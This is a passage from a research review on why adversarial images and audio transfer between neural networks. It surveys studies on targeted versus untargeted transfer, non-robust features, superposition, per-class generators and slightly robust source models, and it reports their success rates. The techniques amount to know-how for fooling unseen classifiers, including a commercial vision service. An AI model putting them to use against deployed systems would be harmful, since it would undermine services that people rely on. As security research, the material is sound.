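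E(x′) = (1/100) · Σⱼ Tⱼ(x′),

where Tⱼ is 1 if the image fools victim j and 0 otherwise. For what they call targeted transfer, Tⱼ is 1 only if the victim also gives the same wrong label as the source. The attack starts from a second image that belongs to a chosen target class, so that label should usually be the attacker's target.

The mean was 0.08 for untargeted transfer and 0.02 for transfer to the same wrong label. No digit exceeded 0.6 on the same-label measure, and very few reached 0.8 even on the untargeted one. These low numbers are little evidence of how stronger attacks would transfer, because this attack moves along the source model's decision boundary and leaves the image only just across it. Carlini and Wagner's tests had already shown that labels rarely transfer from such images.

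Katzir and Elovici repeated the experiment with VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, using 100 photographs, and the means rose to 0.36 and 0.23. In another test, they retrained the source model from new random weights and made matching images on it. The images from the old and new sources had the same result 82% of the time, meaning the victim repeated the wrong label for both or for neither, but this was mostly because neither image transferred. After excluding the images that fooled no victim, agreement dropped to 14%.

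Katzir and Elovici generalize too far when they conclude that an attacker who cannot see inside the victim model has practically no way to predict whether a given image will transfer. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Visformer gave the target label to 93.6% of the images from the strongest attack, so always predicting success would have been right more than nine times out of ten. Katzir and Elovici's observation that results depend heavily on the starting image has better support. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) supports it on ImageNet by drawing 1,000 photographs at random 10,000 times and comparing the highest and lowest transfer rates.

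### Comparing the rates with chance

The 1.6% rate from 2016 is 16 times the 0.1% expected if errors were spread evenly, but only about twice the rate of the failed one-step attacks in the same study. An even spread is an especially poor baseline for near targets, because the second-ranked label probably receives at least 30% of all errors without help from the attacker.

The rate also depends on which images it includes. Among the ImageNet images that fooled the victim in the momentum attacks by Inkawhich and colleagues, the target label appeared 30 to 70 times as often as it would if the wrong labels were evenly spread. In Katzir and Elovici's experiments, fooled victims gave the source's label about 25% of the time on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10, or about 2 and 6 times the 11% expected from an even spread over nine wrong labels. The ImageNet ratios are higher, but they are not directly comparable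 with the ten-label ones either, because the ratio can reach 999 with 1,000 labels and only 9 with ten.

The number of labels cannot explain why victim models repeated the source model's wrong label more than ten times as often on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, because both datasets have ten labels.

The number of labels must still have some effect. If some of the other labels are removed and the victim's logits stay the same, the target can only gain, because it has fewer competitors. How much it gains depends on whether the removed labels scored above it. In the 2016 top-five results, a target in the top five had at most four labels above it, so removing up to four of the strongest competitors for every image would have raised the average rate only from 1.6% to 4.4%.

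A direct test would keep the images and the victim model fixed while gradually shortening the list of labels the model can output. None of these studies ran such a test, so they do not show how much of the difference between ten-label and 1,000-label results comes from the number of labels.

### Demanding more than one label

In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with targets that specified its k highest-ranked labels in order, instead of only the first. For a picture of an airplane with k = 3, the target might be car first, bird second and frog third. There are 10 possible targets for k = 1, 720 for k = 3 and about 3.6 million for k = 10.

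Olivier and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the source model and a ResNet-50 as the victim. For each of 256 images, they drew k labels at random, gave them random probabilities that added up to 1, and optimised the image until the source's output matched these probabilities. The score was the share of the k positions where the model's output was correct, so random answers would score about 10% for any k. The source model's score stayed above 95%. The victim's score was just over 30% for k = 1 and fell close to 10% as k increased.

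This supports the hypothesis with the models and the number of labels held fixed, but the test has two weaknesses. The random draw, as the paper describes it, does not exclude the correct label, so for k = 1 about a tenth of the images may have had their own label as the target. For large k, many neighbouring labels in the target order differ by only one to three percentage points in probability, so a victim model could reproduce the intended probabilities quite closely and still get the order wrong.

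Olivier and colleagues designed the experiment to explain why attacks on speech recognisers rarely transfer. In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) had found that gradient-based attacks almost never transferred, even between two systems with the same design, training data, settings and initial random seed. A speech recogniser outputs a whole sentence, and a vocabulary of 170,000 English words allows about 10²⁶ sequences of five words.

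Olivier and colleagues ran the converse experiment, making a speech attack less specific. They trained five small speech recognisers that differed only in their random seeds. They then altered recordings so that the source model would add the word "But" to the start of an otherwise correct transcription, leaving out recordings that already began with it. The attack succeeded on the source model 96% to 100% of the time. Across the 20 pairs of different models, it transferred 11% to 28% of the time, averaging 18%. For whole sentences, they cite a transfer rate of 0% from earlier work by Abdullah and colleagues.

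The compared attacks differ in more than how specific their targets are. Adding one word leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so the target is also much closer to the original output. The earlier work also used an older, recurrent type of network. Weak optimisation may also have caused the 0%. *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that the earlier perturbations overfit to their source model, and that making them robust to noise may matter more than using similar models.

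### The same demand on different models

The main experiment by Olivier and colleagues is strong evidence that a huge number of possible outputs does not by itself prevent transfer. They optimised 85 recordings on two source models at once, so that each recording would be transcribed as an unrelated sentence of similar length. Both source models were pretrained with self-supervision, in which a network learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden parts of them. They then scored twelve victim models by how many words of the target sentence they got right.

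Six victims were pretrained with self-supervision on the same speech collections as the sources, and scored 50% to 81%. Two others, pretrained with self-supervision on different or additional speech, scored about 20%. The four without self-supervised pretraining scored only 6% to 8%, even though the same recordings disrupted 63% to 91% of their words. All twelve victims received the same recordings and target sentences, so the large differences in score must come from the models.

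Olivier and colleagues propose that an attack with a more specific goal relies on more of the patterns the source model has learned, and that it transfers only if the victim model shares those patterns. A network can transcribe speech using only some of the patterns in a recording, so two networks trained only for transcription may learn different ones. Predicting hidden parts of a recording requires many more patterns, so networks trained to do this probably share more of them. Olivier and colleagues did not measure this overlap directly.

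## Why two fooled models give different wrong answers, 2019 to 2025

Olivier and colleagues proposed that a specific attack transfers only if both models have learned the patterns it relies on. Their proposal extends an older idea about image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial images can fool networks because they contain patterns that help to classify ordinary images.

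### Brittle patterns that help classification

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They define usefulness for two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, with f scaled so that its average is zero. A feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. In other words, f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to do so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

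E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network learns both kinds.

To test whether adversarial changes contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target label for every CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image until an ordinary ResNet-50 gave it that label, and stored the altered image under the target label. The changes were tiny, with a root-mean-square difference of at most about 2.3 grey levels, so to a person the new training images looked wrongly labelled. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. With random targets, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training.

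In a stricter version, the target was always the next label in the list, so the visible content of the images consistently suggested the wrong answer. A network trained on these images could have learned to answer with the next label, but it did so on only 16.2% of ordinary test images and gave the true label on 43.7%. When the images came from a network trained to resist attacks, the figures were 65.5% for the next label and 5.8% for the true one. The perturbations made on the ordinary network must therefore have contained information about the target class.

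Ilyas and colleagues also explain transfer by arguing that networks trained on similar data probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features for one network affects the others too. They trained five architectures on the next-label images from ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones whose normally trained versions were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images. The same relationship held when they counted only the adversarial images that received the target label.

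### Why this explanation predicts too much

If a perturbation adds features of the target class, and other networks use the same features, those networks should also give the target label. On its own, this explanation predicts that targeted attacks transfer about as well as untargeted ones. On ImageNet in 2016, however, targeted attacks transferred 1.6% of the time and untargeted attacks 80%. The explanation also doesn't show why a fooled victim model would choose a label that is neither the true class nor the target.

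The relabelling experiment is consistent with those low rates because it is a more lenient test than transfer. A network that trains on 50,000 altered images can learn a pattern that is faint in each of them, as long as that pattern matches the label more reliably than anything else does. A victim model trained on normal photographs has to classify each altered image on its own, where the faint pattern competes with a clearly visible dog. So 63.3% accuracy after training on the altered images does not mean that their target labels would transfer 63.3% of the time.

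### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, examined which wrong label the victim gives. For an image x′ that fools the source model F₁, they distinguish three results on the victim F₂:

- unfooled: F₂(x′) = y, the correct label
- same mistake: F₂(x′) = F₁(x′), the source model's wrong label
- different mistake: F₂(x′) is wrong, but differs from F₁(x′)

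The experiments used three datasets with ten labels each, Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and STL-10 (colour photographs of 96 by 96 pixels). The victim models ranged from models with other architectures to near-twins of the source model, which had the same architecture and initial weights and differed only because of chance events in training, such as the order of the images.

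Waseda and colleagues measured how similar two networks were by the average distance between their decision boundaries, a metric from Tramèr and colleagues. The closer a victim's boundaries were to the source's, the more often the adversarial images fooled it. For a given source model, the share of images that fooled a victim correlated above 0.99 with the share that made it repeat the source's mistake. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every image that causes the same mistake also counts as fooling the victim. Still, the correlation means that the victims fooled most often were mainly repeating the source's mistakes.

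Even nearly identical models sometimes gave different wrong answers. On STL-10, this happened on about 20% of the images under targeted one-step attacks. One-step attacks often fail to produce the target label even on the source model, as they did in 2016, so the source's wrong label was not always the one the attacker wanted. Some of these images may not have been good examples of any single wrong class.

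Enlarging the perturbation on CIFAR-10 did not reduce the share of cases in which the two models gave different wrong answers. If these cases had occurred because the perturbation moved images toward the same wrong label but not far enough, a larger perturbation should have made the models give the same wrong answer. Larger perturbations had not helped target labels transfer in 2016 either.

Waseda and colleagues also counted the results of a ten-step targeted attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack used VGG-16 as the victim and either ResNet-18 alone or ResNet-18 together with DenseNet-121 as the source.

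| Source | ResNet-18 not fooled | VGG-16 unfooled | Different mistake | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 414 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 1,988 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 |

When the attack used ResNet-18 alone, 4,160 images fooled it without causing the same mistake on VGG-16. VGG-16 still recognised the original object in 94% of them, so disagreement about the wrong label caused few of the failures at this small distortion (an RMSD of at most about 5 grey levels). Such disagreement matters more when the changes are large enough to fool most victim models.

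Adding DenseNet-121 as a second source model nearly doubled the cases in which VGG-16 gave the same wrong label as ResNet-18. Waseda and colleagues say that it also reduced the cases in which VGG-16 gave a different wrong label, but this depends on what they are measured against. They fell from 37% to 20% of VGG-16's errors, but rose slightly as a share of the images that fooled ResNet-18, from 5.5% to 7.2%. The second source mainly made VGG-16 recognise the original class less often and repeat ResNet-18's label more often.

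### A hundred kinds of aircraft

Waseda and colleagues repeated the test on a dataset of aircraft photographs with 100 labels, one for each variant, such as the Boeing 737-700. If a fooled victim model's wrong labels were random, about 1% of them would match the source model's.

Untargeted attacks still caused the two models to make many of the same mistakes. Targeted attacks from ResNet-18 to VGG-16 caused far fewer. VGG-16's errors matched ResNet-18's 9.4% of the time with one step, 6.0% with ten steps and 9.8% with momentum. Both kinds of attack used the same dataset, so the number of labels cannot explain the difference.

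When the two networks made different mistakes after an untargeted one-step attack, they tended to predict different aircraft from the same manufacturer. After a targeted one, they more often predicted aircraft from different manufacturers. Waseda and colleagues suggest that an attack aimed at one particular class has to use patterns peculiar to the source model, which the victim model does not respond to in the same way. They leave the difference between the two kinds of attack as an open question.

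### Can one image contain evidence for two wrong labels?

They explain the different mistakes by arguing that an adversarial image can contain non-robust features of several wrong classes at once, and that networks give these features different weights. Suppose an altered picture of a cat contains a dog pattern of strength 3 and a frog pattern of strength 2. A network that gives the dog pattern full weight and the frog pattern half weight computes 3 for dog and 1 for frog, so it classifies the picture as a dog. A network with the opposite weights computes 1.5 for dog and 2 for frog, so it classifies the same picture as a frog.

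A calculation by Waseda and colleagues shows how much unequal weights can matter. Two networks choose between two labels using 1,000 faint features, each of which points to the correct label only slightly more often than chance. Network A gives the features weights from 1 to 1,000 in order, and network B uses the same weights in reverse. Both are more than 99% accurate. If an attacker reverses the first 500 features, which carry a quarter of A's total weight but three quarters of B's, A is still right more than 90% of the time, while B is right less than 10% of the time. This explains how an attack can fool one network and not another, but not how two fooled networks can give different wrong answers, because that requires at least three labels.

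To test the explanation on real networks, they made images that minimise

Σᵢ L(Fᵢ(x′), tᵢ),

where L is the loss and each network Fᵢ has its own target label tᵢ. If all the targets are the same, this is an ordinary ensemble attack. Waseda and colleagues instead gave two networks different random targets. On CIFAR-10, 95.4% of the images received one chosen label from ResNet-18 and another from VGG-16. The attack succeeded on 92.0% even when the two networks were ResNet-18s with the same initial weights.

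They then ran the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues twice on the same images, once with each network's target as the label. If the images contain useful features of both classes, new networks should be able to learn from either set of labels. The table lists the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images, in percent.

| Images made against | Official label | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
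|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's target | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| | VGG-16's target | 10.2 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10: two ResNet-18s | First network's target | 50.1 | 54.1 |
| | Second network's target | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| STL-10: ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's target | 24.0 | 25.4 |
| | VGG-16's target | 53.7 | 56.0 |

Most of the results are far above the 10% expected from guessing, as they were on Fashion-MNIST. The exception is the new ResNet-18 that learned nothing from VGG-16's targets. A ResNet can probably use VGG-16's features, because with images made against two VGG-16s, a new ResNet-18 reached 63.5% on one network's targets, though only 11.0% on the other's. Some of these training runs may have failed.

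The experiment shows that one image can contain generalisable evidence for two wrong classes, and that two networks can respond to different parts of it. But the attack was designed to add evidence for both classes, whereas an ordinary targeted attack does not push the image towards the different wrong label that the victim gives. A closer test would collect ordinary adversarial images that caused different mistakes, relabel them with the victim's answers and see whether a new network could learn from them. Waseda and colleagues do not claim that non-robust features cause every mistake, whether the two models make the same one or different ones.

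The attack's 92% success rate on near-twins also does not mean that the two networks had learned very different features, because an attacker with access to both can search for any small disagreement between them and enlarge it.

### Errors peculiar to one network

A perturbation could also fool the source model without containing any useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built targeted images that work on one CIFAR-10 network and almost never on another trained in the same way. The method minimises

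L(f(x′), t) + average over i of L(fᵢ(x′), y),

where f is the source model and the fᵢ are ten other ResNet-18s that differ from it only in their random starting weights. Unlike an ensemble attack, it pushes only one network towards the target and keeps the other ten on the correct label.

The next table shows how often the source model, and then a newly trained ResNet-18 outside the group of ten, gave the target label.

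| Attack | Limit on the change | Source model | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's | 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | L2 of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's | L2 of 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled the source model almost as often as the ordinary attack did, but with almost none of the ordinary attack's transfer to other networks. So most images have at least two kinds of perturbation within the same budget, one that affects other networks and one that doesn't.

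Nakkiran describes the gradient of an ordinary attack as a mixture of two components, one that reflects the target class and a random one that exploits quirks of the network. If so, an attack computed on one network fails to transfer its target label when too much of its perturbation budget goes to exploiting quirks. This fits the ensemble results of 2016, because an image cannot get the target label from four networks by exploiting the quirks of one. It also fits the benefit of random resizing, if quirks tend to depend on exact pixel positions.

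Nakkiran then tried the next-label version of the relabelling experiment. A new network trained on images from the ordinary attack, limited to 8/255, gave the true label on 23.7% of unmodified test images. One trained on images from the new attack gave the true label on 2.5% and the next label on 75.9%. Nakkiran concludes that the new attack's perturbations contain no features of the target class and are just "bugs" in the source model.

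The second term of the loss suggests another possible explanation for the relabelling result. It rewards changes that increase ten networks' confidence in the correct label, so it probably adds non-robust features of the original class. A new network trained on the images would then learn to associate those features with the next label, even if the perturbation also contained some weaker features of the target. The low transfer rate holds under either explanation, but the relabelling result is less clear evidence that target features are absent.

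In a published reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such images exist and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also see the result as support for their view, because the perturbations that did not transfer were also useless for training. This fits the trend they had found between how well perturbations transfer and how useful they are for training.

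Nakkiran's other example has no fragile pattern in the data. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could tolerate very large perturbations. A ResNet-18 was also robust after one pass through the data. But once it had memorised 10,000 training examples, including the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. The weakness therefore came from memorising the errors. Two networks that memorise noise in different ways could have different weaknesses, though Nakkiran did not test transfer on this task.

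### Features that depend on the training objective

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are useful in general or only for predicting labels. They used another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues to build two versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on each version with four objectives: supervised learning, which predicts the labels; contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise.

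For the last three, they trained a linear classifier on top of what the network had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got from the original images, so 1 means no loss. Across the four objectives, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On the supervised task alone, Ilyas and colleagues' original results correspond to 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones.

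Adversarial images followed the same pattern. They transferred well among a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks with different training objectives, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one objective than real properties of the objects.

This agrees with Olivier and colleagues' speech experiment, in which attacks transferred best between models pretrained in the same way. It cannot explain the 2016 result, because all five ImageNet networks learned from the same labels with the same kind of objective. Li, Wang and colleagues also measured only how far the victim's accuracy fell. A network trained with another objective might make fewer mistakes on these images, different mistakes, or both.

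### Features that share dimensions

The explanations so far concern which features two networks have learned, while two papers from 2025 examine how a network stores them. Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and a feature seems to correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can store many more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

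The cost is interference. If feature i has the direction vᵢ (of length 1) and the strength aᵢ, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The sum is the interference from all the other features. Few features are active on an ordinary image, so the interference stays small. An attacker can make it large by slightly raising many features whose contributions add up. For example, a hundred features, each with a strength of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.1 with feature j, add 1 to the network's reading of feature j.

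Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They predict that an attack will transfer if the same features overlap in both models. They expect this to be common, because networks tend to overlap features that rarely occur together, and the data determines which features those are. They did not test the prediction. In toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions, they found that more superposition made the networks easier to attack, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. These networks reconstruct their input and give no labels, so they cannot be used to test whether two fooled models give the same wrong label.

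Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) did measure transfer, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first posted in October 2025. Their toy classifier receives evidence for several classes and has to name the class with the most. It first compresses the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. With seven classes and two dimensions, the class directions point outwards from a centre like the spokes of a wheel, so pushing the input towards one class also raises the scores of its neighbours.

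The order of the spokes depends on how strongly the inputs for different classes occur together. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. The rate was 33% when the inputs came in pairs and 98% when a correlation across all classes fixed the order.

This suggests that two networks could make different mistakes even if they recognise the same features. They could arrange those features differently, so that a push towards "dog" also raises the score for "wolf" in one network and "frog" in the other. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features it overlaps.

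But they counted a transfer as successful if the victim changed its answer to any wrong class, so the toy results do not separate target labels from other errors. The 98% is also less surprising because Stevinson and colleagues prove that two networks share their best attack directions if one's arrangement is a rotation of the other's. In their linear toy network, such a rotation leaves every logit unchanged, so the two networks give identical answers to all images and the target label would always transfer too. The cases that matter for ImageNet are those where the arrangements are similar but not the same.

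For real images, they trained small vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34.

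These side effects decide which wrong label wins on a victim model. ImageNet networks may have many of them, since ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 logits from 512 numbers. Yet the overlaps were similar in transformers trained from different random seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between their patterns. Networks of the same design should therefore share most side effects, which would fit Waseda and colleagues' finding that similar networks often make the same mistakes. The comparison covered only networks that differed in their seed, so it does not show whether a ResNet and a transformer overlap the same classes. That question is more relevant to the pairs of models where target labels transfer worst.

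## Making the image carry more of the target class, 2019 to 2026

Many changes to a photograph can make the source model give the target label, and other models may respond to only some of them. An attacker could therefore improve transfer by favouring changes that most models associate with the target class. Since 2019, researchers have tried to do this by imitating real pictures of the target class, and later by changing the source model.

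### Imitating one photograph, then a whole class

The simplest version imitates a single picture. In 2019, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, picked a real photograph of the target class and altered the original until one layer inside the source model responded to both in a similar way. The attack minimises

‖ f_L(x′) − f_L(x_t) ‖₂,

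where f_L(x) is the list of numbers that layer L computes for image x, and x_t is the photograph of the target class. The target label itself is not in the formula. The attack relies on the assumption that networks trained on similar data compute similar features, so an image that imitates x_t inside one network should also imitate it inside another.

For adversarial examples made on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-50, this raised the targeted transfer rate on CIFAR-10 from 42.5%, with the momentum attack, to 75.1%. On ImageNet, with the same two architectures, the targeted rate rose only from 2.25% to 2.57%, although the share of images that ResNet-50 misclassified rose from 47.8% to 80.6%.

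Inkawhich and colleagues inferred that the direction to a nearby decision boundary is similar in the two ImageNet networks, but that the classes are arranged differently overall. They also found that the ImageNet network did not separate its classes well at any layer, so moving towards one picture of a class may not lead into a large region of that class.

Their figures support the second point. ResNet-50 gave the target label to 8.6% of the ImageNet images that DenseNet-121 had also given it to. ResNet-50's rate over all the images was only 2.57%, so DenseNet-121 can have given the target label to at most about 30% of all the images. Much of the failure therefore happened on DenseNet-121, the source model, rather than in transfer.

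In 2020, Inkawhich and colleagues targeted the whole class instead of a single picture. For each target class, they trained a small network to estimate the probability that an image belongs to that class from its features at one layer of the source model. The attack changes the image to raise this probability, and its best version also pushes the features away from those of the original photograph.

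With random targets from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the targeted transfer rate from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 rose from 2.2% to 30.9%. Without the reward for moving away from the original features, it was 18.1%, so a good part of the gain came from disrupting them rather than from imitating the target.

Attacks on layers around the middle of the network worked best, and they raised the estimated probability of the target class throughout the victim model. Attacks on early layers often fooled the victim but seldom produced the target label. Attacks on the output changed the source model's last layers the most, but not necessarily the victim's. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that early layers have not yet formed the classes, while late layers process them in a way specific to each network.

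Later results show that an attack on the output layer can also transfer well. The feature attack, which ran for 10 steps, transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 24.3% of the time. Zhao and colleagues reached 72.5% on the same pair in 300 steps by raising only the target logit. Features from the middle of a network may be most useful when the attack is short. They also did little for a weak source model, since the best attack from VGG-19 averaged only 2.3%.

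### A generator for each target class

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, attributed the earlier failures to the use of information about class boundaries, which differs between models. For each target class, they trained a separate generator, a network that takes any photograph and returns an altered version. The source model stays fixed during this training and is used only to compare the altered photographs with real ones of the target class.

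The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ · log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ),

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Let P′ be the source model's output for an altered photograph, passed through softmax, and Q its output for a real photograph of the target class. The main part of the loss is KL(P′ ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P′). Cross-entropy asks only for a high probability of the target label, whereas this loss also asks for the smaller probabilities that a real picture of the target would give to other labels. Naseer and colleagues applied the same loss to rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of the photographs, and added a term for how similar the images in a batch are to one another.

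The targeted transfer rate from VGG-19 to a wide version of ResNet-50 was 32.6%, averaged over ten target classes, with each pixel changed by at most 16 grey levels. The best earlier generator reached 8.4%, and optimising Li and colleagues' loss separately for each image reached 2.0%.

The results for DenseNet-121 as the victim help separate the effect of the generator from that of the new loss. The table gives targeted transfer rates in percent.

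| Attack | From VGG-19 | From ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate optimisation of each image, with random resizing | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Generator with cross-entropy | 16.2 | 71.7 |
| Generator of Naseer and colleagues | 45.8 | 81.6 |

With ResNet-50 as the source, most of the improvement came simply from using a generator. A generator trained with ordinary cross-entropy depends on the model's class boundaries as much as any earlier attack, yet it reached 71.7%, so dependence on those boundaries cannot have been the main obstacle for this pair. A generator has to produce changes that work on tens of thousands of photographs, which probably keeps it from relying on many of the source model's quirks. With VGG-19 as the source, changing the loss and training made more difference than using a generator.

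With an ordinary source model, the new loss also relies on how the classifier separates the classes, because the outputs it compares are the 1,000 class scores. A better test used a source model trained on images without labels, which therefore had no class boundaries. A generator trained on that model transferred target labels better than two earlier generators that depended on a classification layer. Targeted transfer therefore does not require class boundaries, even if they did less harm than Naseer and colleagues supposed.

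The pattern that the generator adds seems to depend little on what is in the original picture. When the generator was trained on paintings instead of photographs, the transfer rate from VGG-19 to the wide ResNet was 31.0%, almost the same as before.

The success rate depends much more on how the victim model was trained. One set of tests used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source and several other ResNet-50s as victims. A victim trained on both normal photographs and stylised ones, in which an artistic style replaces the original textures, gave the target label 87.4% of the time. Another, trained only on stylised images and so forced to rely more on shape, gave it 30.2% of the time. Much of the evidence for the target that the models share is therefore probably texture. The rate also fell to 2.0% on a ResNet-50 trained to resist moderately small adversarial changes.

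### Slightly robust source models

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial changes, also affects how useful the network is as a source model. It alters each training image to raise the network's loss as much as possible within some distance ε, then trains the network to label the altered image correctly. A slightly robust model is one trained with a very small ε.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) gave a reason to expect such models to be good sources. A normal network might recognise a dog partly by the texture of its nose, but other small parts of the dog would predict the label just as well, so two normal networks can learn different parts. A robust network has to use larger patterns, which are harder to disturb, and there may be fewer of these to choose from.

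To test this, they made CIFAR-10 images that reproduce the features of a chosen network. They made each one by altering a random picture until the network's second-to-last layer responded as it did to a particular test image. They then counted how often a separately trained standard ResNet-50 gave these pictures the test image's label. It did so for 58.3% of the pictures made with a standard network and 79.9% of those made with a slightly robust one. Pictures made with a robust network also change more visibly, which could explain part of the difference. But the figure fell to 56.3% with a considerably more robust network, so visibility cannot be the whole explanation.

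Adversarial images followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, using a slightly robust source model improved untargeted transfer a little and targeted transfer a lot, so counting only misclassifications would have missed most of the benefit.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, then ran a much larger test on ImageNet. They used ten ResNet-50s, one standard and nine trained with values of ε from 0.01 to 5, measured as an L2 distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. An ε of 0.1, spread over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, typically changes each value by only about 0.07 grey levels.

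They chose 1,000 validation photographs, one from each class, and randomly assigned each label as the target for exactly one photograph. They ran the attack for 300 iterations with momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing, and limited the change to 16/255. The following table shows the targeted transfer rates in percent, where −z_t is again the loss that raises only the target logit.

| Source ResNet-50 | Loss | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT | CLIP |
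|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 9.6 | 40.5 | 10.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Standard | −z_t | 40.0 | 77.9 | 43.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 59.4 | 78.8 | 50.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | −z_t | 78.8 | 84.0 | 73.1 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| ε = 1 | Cross-entropy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 58.2 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| ε = 1 | −z_t | 62.4 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

With −z_t, switching from the standard source to the one with ε = 0.1 nearly doubled the rate on VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT. On CLIP, which was trained to match images with written descriptions and never on ImageNet's labels, the rate rose from 0.4% to 11.2%. The source design, the photographs and the attack stayed the same, so the source model's training must have caused the difference.

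The slightly robust source also made up for much of the weakness of cross-entropy. On VGG-16, the standard source with −z_t reached 40.0%, while the slightly robust source with cross-entropy reached 59.4%. At ε = 1, cross-entropy did better than −z_t on the three convolutional victims in the table. This may be because a robust network is less confident in the target, so its cross-entropy gradient takes longer to fade, but the experiment did not test this.

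This experiment's results can safely be compared only with each other. The standard source model reached 43.6% on Inception-v3, while Zhao and colleagues had measured 9.4% with nominally the same pair of models and loss. On VGG-16 it reached 40.0%, lower than their 62.7%. The two groups used different trained weights and different settings for the random resizing.

Zeng and colleagues also used a slightly robust source model to reach a high targeted success rate on Google Cloud Vision, but their attack was stronger too, so the source model may explain only part of that rate.

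### Why more robustness stops helping

On convolutional victims, transfer peaked near ε = 0.1 and then declined. Springer and colleagues suggest that a network trained to resist larger changes stops using many non-robust features that ordinary networks still use. Altering those features doesn't help an attack on that network, so the resulting image contains less evidence of the target class for an ordinary victim.

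Springer and colleagues also tested the images on robust networks, trained with ε = 3. Images made on the standard source did not transfer to these networks, but success rose substantially as the source became more robust. The images from the more robust sources must therefore have contained strong evidence for the target, of a kind that robust networks use more than ordinary ones do. This counts against the alternative explanation that a very robust source is hard to attack, so its images contain little of the target in any form.

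The best source thus depends on the victim. ViT and CLIP gave the target label more often with the ε = 1 source than with the ε = 0.1 source, while VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 gave it less often. An attacker who doesn't know the victim would have to compromise between the two.

### Do the features transfer with the label?

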